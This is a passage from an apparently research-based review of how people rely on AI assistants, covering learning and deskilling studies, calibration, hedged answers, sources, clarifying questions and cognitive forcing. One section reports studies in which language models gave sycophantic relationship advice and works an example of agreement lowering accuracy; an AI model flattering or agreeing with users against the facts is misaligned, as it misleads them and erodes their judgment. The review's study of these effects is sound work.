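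On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use ChatGPT scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. That test had only five questions, and the evidence for the gain is moderate (*p* = .034). A week later, the ChatGPT group scored 5.1 points higher on a different test. Their essays were only slightly better than the other students' while they had the AI, but the essays they wrote without it a week later were clearer and more relevant.

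The AI took over different work here than in the maths experiment, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. In the maths classes, students let GPT Base do the steps that the exam would test. In the college experiment, ChatGPT did some of the drafting, while the test was about the topic. Students with access spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information, which mattered more for the test. Their clearer essays a week later don't quite fit this explanation, since they had practised writing less.

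Most of them also used ChatGPT to learn. The most common use was to have it explain concepts. Among the students who used it, Contractor and Reyes classified 49% as working with the AI in this way and 32% as having it do the work for them. The first group still had its gains in test scores a week later, while the second group's essays lost the improvement they had shown with the AI. The students chose how to use it, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between the six patterns among programmers.

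Contractor and Reyes combined their results with those of 13 randomised experiments and found that AI raised learning by an average of 0.18 standard deviations. The losses often came from experiments in which the AI could do the practice for the learner, such as GPT Base (−0.19), and the gains from set-ups in which the AI coached people or a teacher guided its use. Because the set-ups differed so much, the average is a poor guide to what an ordinary student gets from an ordinary chatbot.

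Other experiments have found little change either way. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people with less education did slightly better on a follow-up exercise after using AI, with no sign of harm to anyone. The researchers avoid calling this learning because the exercise came immediately afterwards and didn't test the same skills on a new task. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they had it but had no detectable effect on their skill later.

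### After weeks, months and years

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and tested people immediately afterwards, so they show what people failed to learn in one sitting. People might catch up the next day, or the losses might build up. The few longer studies give some support to both.

Fan describes a 2025 experiment by Barcaui in which 120 students studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower.

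*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses almost three years of records from a commercial maths platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could easily solve. Their later results on these problems fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones, as one would expect if students were copying answers and learning less. Nobody assigned students to use AI, and the records don't show who used it. But other causes, such as a general decline in effort, would not easily explain why unsupervised results improved.

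The evidence from competitive programming is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers 10,419 users of a website where programmers practise and compete. Those whose practice looked AI-assisted, with more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections, improved their ratings slightly less after ChatGPT's release. A shift of one standard deviation towards this style was associated with a smaller gain, by about 6% of the average gain. Among users who had qualified for contests that ban AI, the association was smaller and not statistically significant. Yao suggests that these users used AI to support their practice rather than replace it. However, Yao could not observe who used AI, and the change in practice style didn't clearly coincide with the release of ChatGPT or of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

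Experienced people may lose skills they already have. After several clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy, doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. This is one of the few findings about existing skills rather than learning new ones, and the possible harm is serious. But the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between the two periods, which could explain the drop.

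Call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it, according to a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that Yao cites. They may have learned from its suggestions, though some of the improvement could have come from ordinary experience.

A three-month experiment with patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues, which Yao also describes, suggests why average results may keep conflicting. The AI improved the lawyers' drafting while they had it. In a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used the AI did better than lawyers who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it gained nothing on average, but more of them did either well or badly than among those who hadn't. The researchers think some juniors had used the AI to learn faster, while others had let it take the place of learning.

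## Why people and tasks differ

Researchers studying why people use the same AI in such different ways for the same work have mostly looked at characteristics of the people, such as how critically they think, how much they trust the AI and how much they know.

Hou, Zhu and Sudarshan (2025) surveyed 808 undergraduates for a study in the *British Journal of Educational Technology*. Students who scored higher on critical thinking reported more reflective, cautious and collaborative use, while those with greater trust in AI reported more thoughtless use. AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI works and how to use and judge it, also affected how students used AI, partly through its effect on critical thinking.

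### What a path analysis can show

These results come from a *path analysis*, in which researchers draw arrows from supposed causes to supposed effects and use regression to estimate the strength of each arrow. In an invented example, students one standard deviation higher in AI literacy are 0.5 standard deviations higher in critical thinking. Among equally literate students, one standard deviation more critical thinking goes with 0.4 standard deviations more cautious use. The path from literacy through critical thinking to cautious use then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If literacy also has a direct link of 0.10 with cautious use, the total is 0.30, and the path through critical thinking accounts for two thirds of it.

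The word "carries" is not evidence of cause, because the researchers choose which way the arrows point. With three measures and an arrow between each pair, the model reproduces the correlations exactly whether critical thinking leads to cautious use or the other way round. Students might become more critical because they have caught a chatbot making mistakes. Daniel might trust his chatbot because he has got decent marks by pasting in its replies for a term. Another factor, such as interest in the course, could also affect all the answers. A survey taken at one moment can't rule these explanations out. Researchers would have to change randomly chosen students' critical thinking or trust in AI and see whether their use of it changed.

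In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) treat critical thinking about AI as a distinct disposition. In six studies with 1,341 people, they developed a 13-item questionnaire on which higher scores went with more accurate fact-checking. It measures three factors: verifying what the AI says, wanting to learn how it works and where it fails, and reflecting on the wider consequences of relying on it. People who scored higher tended to be more open to new experiences, more outgoing and more cheerful. They also used AI more often, so frequent use is not a sign of careless use. Lau and colleagues suggest that verifying can become a habit that takes little effort.

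### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked about particular tasks instead of general attitudes. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of that use. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically and rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, their own ability to do it without AI, and their ability to evaluate the output. Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples.

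The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes answer. A coefficient of *b* multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *b*. The last column shows how each coefficient would change a 60% chance of thinking critically.

| One point more confidence in | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | −0.69 | 0.50 | 43% |
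| Oneself | 0.26 | 1.30 | 66% |
| One's ability to evaluate the output | 0.31 | 1.36 | 67% |

General trust in generative AI made no detectable difference once the model included these ratings. This fits the idea of functional specificity, which is that people's trust in a chatbot can differ from one task to another.

However, less critical thinking isn't the same as over-reliance. People may have been confident in the AI because it had always done that job well, in which case they had less reason to scrutinise it. People also judged their own critical thinking, and those who think highly of their abilities may assume they used them.

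Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, observed how 50 computing students responded to a chatbot's suggestions on 14 Python problems. Each problem came with one suggestion. Eight suggestions were right and six contained a deliberate error, and they appeared in random order. The researchers measured appropriate reliance as the share of all suggestions that a student handled correctly, by following a right one or rejecting a wrong one. The table shows the statistically significant correlations.

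| Student's own rating | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming knowledge | .37 | – | −.44 |
| Confidence in programming | .33 | – | −.31 |
| Enjoyment of thinking problems through | .37 | – | −.31 |
| AI literacy | – | – | – |
| Trust in the chatbot, afterwards | −.30 | .44 | – |
| Satisfaction with it, afterwards | −.29 | .35 | – |

Students who knew more about programming apparently did better because they accepted more of the good suggestions, not because they caught more of the bad ones. The middle column therefore doesn't support Pitts and colleagues' conclusion that knowledge protects students against flawed advice. With only 50 students, a correlation must reach about .28 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest protective effect. In Shaw and Nave's larger experiments, people who got less enjoyment from thinking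 or had lower fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about new problems) did follow wrong answers more often.

Trust in AI before the task didn't predict over-reliance either, but trust in the chatbot afterwards did. Pitts and colleagues suspect a loop in which each suggestion a student accepts makes them trust the next one more. A simpler explanation is that students who missed the chatbot's errors followed them and saw no reason to trust it less.

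Professional experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice, according to *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When people saw only the AI's verdict and it was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online participants 75.5%. When they saw only the AI's reasoning, the two groups didn't differ significantly.

Confidence can also go with less thinking. In *Why Johnny Can't Think* (2026), students who trusted generative AI and used it routinely reported less mental engagement, and those who were confident with computers were more prone to this. This may not contradict the findings of Lee and colleagues and Pitts and colleagues, who asked about confidence in doing the task. A student could easily be confident in handling the tool without being confident in the task.

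### Does AI literacy help?

The findings on AI literacy conflict more seriously. The path analysis linked it to better habits, and *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) found a much stronger link. Each extra point of AI literacy on a seven-point scale was associated with about 90% lower odds of being mainly a Dependent user rather than a Strategic one. Pitts and colleagues found no link between AI literacy and any form of reliance.

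The wording of the survey items may explain part of Hossain's result. One literacy item covers the ability to detect errors and bias in AI content, and one Strategic reliance item covers verifying facts in AI text. Students who think of themselves as careful will agree with both. The estimate is also based on only 17 Dependent users, and the survey appears to be the one behind Hossain and Nawmi's scale, so the result doesn't independently confirm their findings.

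All these studies had students rate their own AI literacy, although such ratings barely predict how people do on a test of AI knowledge. The measures also mix different things. Someone can know how a language model is trained without knowing whether a canteen opens 52 weeks a year. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researcher Robin Welsch suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. There is better evidence that a habit of checking helps than that technical knowledge does.

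Some people avoid AI for ethical reasons, which have little to do with skill or trust. Hossain found that about 13% of students who answered an open question declined to use it on these grounds. They may miss correct help, but teaching them how accurate AI is would not address their objection.

### Judging the AI and oneself

To meet the standard of strategy-graded reliance, people need to estimate both the AI's chance of being right and their own. Suppose someone gets 60 questions in 100 right but thinks she gets 85. Even if she knows that an AI gets 80 right, she will ignore it and lose 20 correct answers. If she instead gets 85 right but thinks she gets 60, she will defer to the AI and lose five.

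*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge their own results when they use AI. Participants answered 20 logic questions from an American law school admission test, consulting ChatGPT at least once on each, and then estimated how many they had got right. The second study added a group without AI and promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

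| Group | Correct out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The headline of the Aalto release overstates these results. People overestimated their scores just as much without ChatGPT as with it. AI also didn't make people worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Given one of each at random, they would have been more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, where 50% is chance. The paper's title describes the results better, because people scored higher with AI but were no better at judging how they had done.

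Participants in Study 1 also estimated how many of the 20 questions they would have got right without AI and how many ChatGPT would have got right alone. Good reliance requires both estimates. On average, they guessed 11.6 for themselves, whereas an earlier sample of 3,543 people working alone had averaged 9.5. They guessed 17.7 for ChatGPT, which averaged 13.7. (The spread of the answers shows that a few people entered impossible figures above 20, which slightly raised the average guess for ChatGPT.) They were right that ChatGPT was better than they were, but they believed it was wrong about 11% of the time when it was wrong about 32% of the time, so checking its answers would have seemed much less worthwhile than it was.

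People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of about .2 in both studies. How people worked with ChatGPT made little difference to their scores. The 145 who described relying on it heavily, typically by copying and pasting, averaged 13.0, and the 31 who described it as a partner averaged 13.1. But those who described it as a partner thought they had got 18.2 right on average, compared with 16.8 for those who relied on it heavily. Perhaps people trust a result more when they feel they worked on it together with the AI, though 31 people are too few to be sure.

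Without AI, weaker performers usually overestimate themselves more than stronger ones, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which this pattern disappeared when people used ChatGPT. That isn't necessarily an improvement. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that people normally learn how competent they are from the quality of what they produce, and that AI breaks this connection. For example, a beginner's essay written with AI can read like an expert's.

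In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants predicted their score on a six-question final test. On average, they underestimated it by 0.93 questions if they had practised without AI and by 0.53 if they had used AI with no special safeguards. The differences across all five groups were not statistically significant. The students in Turkey, by contrast, didn't notice that ordinary ChatGPT had lowered their marks, so it is unclear when AI distorts people's view of what they have learned.

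### Stakes, familiarity and the cost of checking

The same person also treats different tasks differently. Hou and colleagues found clear differences between designing a maze and drafting a policy. Lee and colleagues found no effect of whether people used AI to create something, find information or get advice, but these categories are probably too broad to show such differences.

The workers' own explanations suggest that stakes, time and familiarity matter more. Of the 319 workers, 116 said they thought critically to avoid bad consequences, including a pharmacist who could have been suspended for errors in a professional development record. Another 55 said they hadn't because the task was trivial, and 44 said they lacked time, including a sales representative with a daily quota. And 58 had trouble judging the output, often because they didn't know the subject.

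Pitts and colleagues cite a proposal by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people unconsciously weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. A simple version of this calculation compares three ways of working. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *L* the cost of using a wrong answer, *c* the cost of checking and *s* the cost of doing the work oneself. Assume that a check catches every error and that people working alone make none. The expected costs are

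accept without checking: *pL*

check, and redo the work if it is wrong: *c* + *ps*

work alone: *s*

Suppose the canteen costing takes Bilal an hour to do himself (*s*) and ten minutes to check (*c*). Checking is better than accepting the AI's answer if the loss from an error, *L*, is greater than *s* + *c*/*p*, where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong 32% of the time, he should check whenever an error would be worse than losing about 91 minutes. If he believes, like the participants with the logic questions, that it is wrong only 11% of the time, he won't check unless an error would be worse than losing about 151 minutes.

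Checking must also be quick enough compared with solving. It is better than working alone only if *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*s*, which is about 41 minutes here. Someone who works in the canteen can spot the 52 weeks in seconds. But to check how much food the canteen throws away in a week, Bilal might have to weigh the waste for a week, as he would without AI. When checking takes as long as solving, cautious use no longer makes sense, and the choice is between accepting the answer and doing the work.

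The calculation also explains some apparently careless behaviour. One worker who wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT didn't check them because colleagues did so later. Errors therefore did the worker little harm and may have done the firm none. Payment with feedback made Shaw and Nave's participants reject more wrong answers, as one would expect if errors mattered more to them. Under a time limit, each minute of checking takes away time needed for the rest of the task.

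Checking AI output is also practice in critical thinking. Lee and colleagues warn that people who think critically only when the stakes are high may be out of practice when they need to do it. They base this on older research on automation, and their survey didn't test it. If they are right, skipping any one check can make sense, but skipping many makes later checks slower and less reliable.

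## How the AI's own behaviour changes reliance

Bilal has to estimate how likely the AI is to be wrong and how long a check would take to decide whether to check the canteen costing. The AI's reply affects both estimates. Words like "I'm not sure, but" make an error seem more likely, and a link to the canteen's opening dates makes checking quicker. A long answer or a friendly greeting may also make him more confident in the answer, although neither is evidence that it is right.

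Researchers can test such a feature by comparing how often people accept right and wrong answers with and without it. Reliance becomes better calibrated only if the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers widens, not if people simply accept more or fewer answers of both kinds.

### Hedged answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. One of these groups saw answers without hedges. The other two saw hedges on half of the answers, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

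People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for those who saw plain answers. They also got more questions right (72.8% against 63.9%). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without any AI got 74.2% right, so the first-person hedges mainly undid harm that this very unreliable AI had caused.

An exploratory analysis compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group:

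| Group and answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First person, not hedged | 92% | 56% |
| First person, hedged | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal, not hedged | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal, hedged | 83% | 52% |

Both kinds of hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones, even though the researchers placed the hedges at random, regardless of whether an answer was right. This is probably because hedges led people to check answers in other sources, which can reveal the wrong ones. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others.

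Random hedging would still do harm if the AI were usually right. On these figures, a first-person hedge loses 3.0 of every 100 right answers and prevents 8.4 of every 100 errors. If *q* is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, hedging improves results only if

8.4*q* > 3.0(1 − *q*)

so *q* must be above about 26%. For the impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that is right 95% of the time, hedges would help only on the few answers most likely to be wrong, so the system needs a way to identify them.

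### What models know and what people think they know

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and its probability for the answer it gives, called *model confidence*, is a fairly good guide to whether that answer is right. Users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how much of this confidence the text conveys to users. Each of the 301 participants read 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

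The researchers measured how far confidence was from accuracy with the *expected calibration error*. They sorted answers into groups by confidence, then calculated

error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group × |average confidence − share right|)

Suppose someone is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 50% confident in another 40, of which 20 are right. The error is 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.60| + 0.4 × |0.50 − 0.50| = 0.18. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had a much larger error than the models' own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the *calibration gap*. On the multiple-choice questions, it came mainly from people overestimating the models' accuracy.

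There was also a *discrimination gap*. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, where chance is 50%, a model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, while people's confidence was higher for it only about 59% or 60% of the time.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the replies sounded and how long they were. Longer explanations made people more confident in both right and wrong answers, but no better at telling them apart. People picked out the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with replies of about nine words that gave no reasons. A student who asks a chatbot to elaborate may therefore feel surer of its answer without having better reason to believe it.

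The wording of the hedge also had a strong effect. To simulate an AI that hedges accurately, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low, and both gaps narrowed. Participants had also seen many mismatched hedges, so people might pay more attention to an AI whose hedges they had learned to trust.

However, their decisions didn't improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also had to choose an answer, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions. They knew little about the subjects, and suspecting that one of four options is wrong doesn't show which of the others is right. The participants in the medical experiment, by contrast, could look things up. Hedges seem most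 useful to people who have another way of finding the answer.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An AI can also give people explanations and sources to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two options. For every question, they saw one reply from a fictional assistant, "Theta", which was wrong half the time. The reply came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources.

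| Reply contained | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | +5 |
| All three | 80% | 77% | +3 |

The first gap is negative because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers tended to seem more plausible. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, which improves calibration.

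Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and people clicked a link in only about a quarter of the replies that had links. When the assistant was wrong, people who clicked got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click and about 20% for those with no links. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links themselves may have helped less than these figures suggest.

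Some participants also treated missing links as a warning, and 29 said they had rejected answers for that reason. This worked here because the links were real and mostly accurate, but it would work badly with an AI that attached irrelevant links to a false answer.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident on particular questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

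An explanation could instead tell people why the AI is unsure. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 208 people who each assessed eight claims. For each claim, they saw an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two evidence documents that they could open on the same page. They chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the uncertainty that showed where the evidence agreed or conflicted, and a third got no explanation.

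| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

The differences among the groups were not statistically significant. All three groups were far better at telling right answers from wrong ones than Theta's users had been, probably because the evidence was accessible, as 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. But the two experiments used different questions, and Warren and colleagues had no group without evidence. Participants could also choose "more research" without having to do it, whereas in real work somebody would have to.

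In the group that got no explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. The explanations apparently replaced some reading of the evidence without making decisions noticeably better or worse.

The certainty percentage affected decisions more. People used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. High certainty was, by design, equally common for right and wrong verdicts, so it increased reliance on both.

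### Tone, habit and subject

Some features of a reply affect reliance even when people can't see the answer. In *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game with several AI agents. Players saw a question and only the start of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They could rely on the hidden answer, which earned a point if it was right and a penalty if it was wrong, or say they would look it up later, which scored nothing.

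*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which used a similar task, shows that a reply's opening words strongly affect whether people rely on it. People relied on 4% of replies beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of those beginning "I'm completely sure it's". Reliance sometimes differed even between phrases with almost the same meaning, such as "I'm pretty sure it's" (52%) and "I'm pretty confident it's" (84%). All these percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so part of the difference between those last two may be chance.

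Zhou and colleagues changed the context in three experiments with 50 people each. In one, an agent began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!". The greetings made the agent seem much warmer, but raised reliance by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The paper also reports a 30% difference in reliance between people with different opinions of an agent's competence, but this isn't the effect of adding a greeting.

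Another experiment found that people interpret an agent's wording relative to how confident it usually sounds. They relied less on moderately confident wording from an agent that normally sounded very sure than from one that normally sounded unsure. A phrase such as "I believe it's" therefore can't convey the same probability in every system.

People also relied more on agents answering questions about mathematics than about law (90% versus 83% with confident wording). The certainty of the wording mattered far more than the subject. Across the five subjects, reliance was 83% to 90% with confident wording, 50% to 60% with moderate wording and 6% to 15% with uncertain wording.

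Relying more on the AI in mathematics could be sensible if the AI is better at it. The game can't show whether it is sensible, because it records whether people relied on an answer but not whether they could tell a right answer from a wrong one. A greeting is the same whether the answer that follows is right or wrong, so any effect it has on reliance should apply to both.

Running such experiments for every new model is expensive, so developers might like to use simulated people instead. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) had language models play the participants and compared their choices with the published human rates for the five subjects. The closest model in their main comparison was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. The smallest model looked up every answer, and another nearly always relied on the agent when the wording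 was confident or moderate.

The simulated users also failed to reproduce the differences between subjects. The closest model's estimates of these differences were off by 8.3 points on average. Assuming no differences at all would give an error of 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with new people would give about 3.5. This was not an exact replication, because the original records weren't available and Wang and Hu had to guess which wording went with which question. But the errors are large enough to show that these models were a poor substitute for people in this task.

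### Clarifying questions

Asking what the user wants before answering can help a chatbot give a more suitable answer, but the user may also think the chatbot has taken care of everything. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied both effects with 180 people who got help with everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the others got the recommendation immediately.

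Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of the stated requirements. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it personally or have someone else do it. A flawed reply followed that preference but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the error by comparing the reply with the instructions beside it.

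| Recommendations accepted unchanged | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Met every requirement | 61% | 76% |
| Broke one requirement | 39% | 52% |

Acceptance rose by 15 points for sound recommendations and 13 for flawed ones, so the gap between the two hardly changed. Some of the increase was a benefit. People who had answered questions were less likely to ask for changes based on their preferences (11% of cases against 19%), presumably because the recommendations suited them better. But they also spent less time reviewing each reply (55 seconds against 81) and felt less need to double-check it. Their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

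People were more likely to accept a recommendation with an error when the error was on a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). They may have felt that the topic was settled, or the personalised paragraph may have looked more carefully thought out. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the assistant's replies always reflected the answers people had just given.

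### Agreement and familiarity

*Sycophancy*, in which a model flatters or agrees with users when it should not, creates a different problem because it gives people less to reject. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that several language models gave more sycophantic advice about relationships than people did. In experiments, such advice made people less willing to act considerately towards others in a conflict.

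Sycophancy could also reduce accuracy, as the earlier 100-question example illustrates. The person got 60 questions right alone and 78 with an AI that contradicted her correctly 32 times and wrongly 12 times.

Now suppose that she tells the AI her answer first, and it agrees with her in half of the cases where it would otherwise have objected. It now contradicts her correctly 16 times and wrongly 6 times. If she still accepts three quarters of the correct objections and half of the wrong ones, she gets 60 + 12 − 3 = 69 answers right. Her RAIR and RSR are still .75 and .50, because they are calculated only from disagreements. A study that reported only these ratios would miss that she got nine fewer answers right.

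Personalisation might have a similar effect if people lower their guard with an AI that seems to know them. Akbulut and colleagues tested this with 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations, one given their answers to an initial survey, or one given no personal information.

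After the last conversation, participants listed alternative uses for a paperclip. They could open a panel with 20 AI suggestions. The researchers considered ten of these plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. They offered participants $0.10 for each plausible use, up to 20, and another $2 if all 20 were plausible. They measured over-reliance by counting how many impossible suggestions people copied.

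Personalisation made no detectable difference to how many impossible suggestions people copied. Compared with the control group, people whose chatbot had a memory copied 0.12 more on average, and those whose chatbot knew their survey answers copied 0.17 more. The standard errors were 0.20, so the data fit poorly with an increase of much more than half a suggestion out of ten. The memory group copied 0.48 more plausible suggestions, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests.

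The task is a weak test of over-reliance. Some of the "impossible" uses are possible, since a magnetised paperclip can replace a compass needle and people do pick locks with paperclips. Copying a bad suggestion lost people money only if they would otherwise have earned the $2 bonus. Everyone saw the same prepared suggestions, which had nothing to do with relationships. The result suggests that personalised conversations don't make people careless about AI in general, but it doesn't show how people would treat a wrong answer tailored to them.

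Repeated use seemed to matter more than personalisation. Over the five days, participants in every group came to feel closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and became more willing to take its advice. In the first session, participants with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than the control group.

The chatbot may also have displaced other sources of help. After the study, people in the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice than before. This didn't happen in the group whose chatbot knew their survey answers. Every participant used a chatbot, so opinions may have changed for some other reason during the week.

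### What developers ask of their models

Design guidance draws on some of this research. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* gives first-person hedges as one way to show that an AI may be wrong. It also warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with the product's users. Such tests should measure more than satisfaction, because people who answered the clarifying questions were more satisfied but also accepted more errors.

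Developers also write general rules for how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, whether reliance is acceptable depends partly on whether the person would endorse it on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, includes human agency among its main values.

Anthropic's test is about over-reliance that can happen even when every answer is right. The canteen manager would probably endorse having a chatbot write the plan, but Daniel might not. If both made the same request, the model would have to infer the difference from context or ask. It would also have to decide what to do if Daniel said he only wanted the finished report.

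The experiments in this section provide little evidence on whether models follow such rules, because researchers usually wrote or selected the replies to control them. One exception is a small preliminary study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which 16 people used ChatGPT freely in June 2024. ChatGPT provided sources in only 17 of 48 tasks, although sources later proved the most helpful feature for telling right answers from wrong ones. When participants saw examples of prompts that asked for sources, the number rose to 30. To test Anthropic's rule, researchers would also need to ask people some time later whether they were glad they had handed the work over.

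## Ways to improve reliance

Teachers, employers and product designers can change when a model's answer appears, what people have to do before accepting it, how easily they can check it and what training they get, though they often can't change how the model answers. These measures target different patterns of use, and researchers have mostly tested them while people still had access to the AI.

| Measure | Intended effect | Pattern it targets | Outcome tested |
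|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | People think before they can accept an answer | Less thoughtless use | Mostly assisted |
| Checkable explanations | People find errors faster | More cautious use | Assisted |
| Help only on request | People try alone first | Less thoughtless use | Assisted |
| Warnings and short texts | People expect errors | More cautious use | Assisted |
| Workshops | People practise questioning prompts and replies | More reflective use | Assisted |
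| Tasks that require a check | People can't finish by copying | More cautious use | Unaided, but only predicted |

The table doesn't cover collaborative use because none of these measures encourages people to discuss AI output with group mates. Payment with feedback, which made people reject more wrong answers, belongs on the same list, as do tutors that give hints instead of solutions.

### Making people think first

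*Cognitive forcing* means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them.

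In the ordinary versions, the advice appeared immediately. In the three forcing versions, people answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it.

| Right ingredient picked | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time if the advice appeared immediately and 48% of the time with forcing. Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI.

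Forcing also didn't improve results overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages in the table imply that when it was right, people answered about 67% of questions correctly with forcing and 72% without. The loss from ignoring good advice apparently roughly cancelled out the gain from ignoring bad advice.

Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

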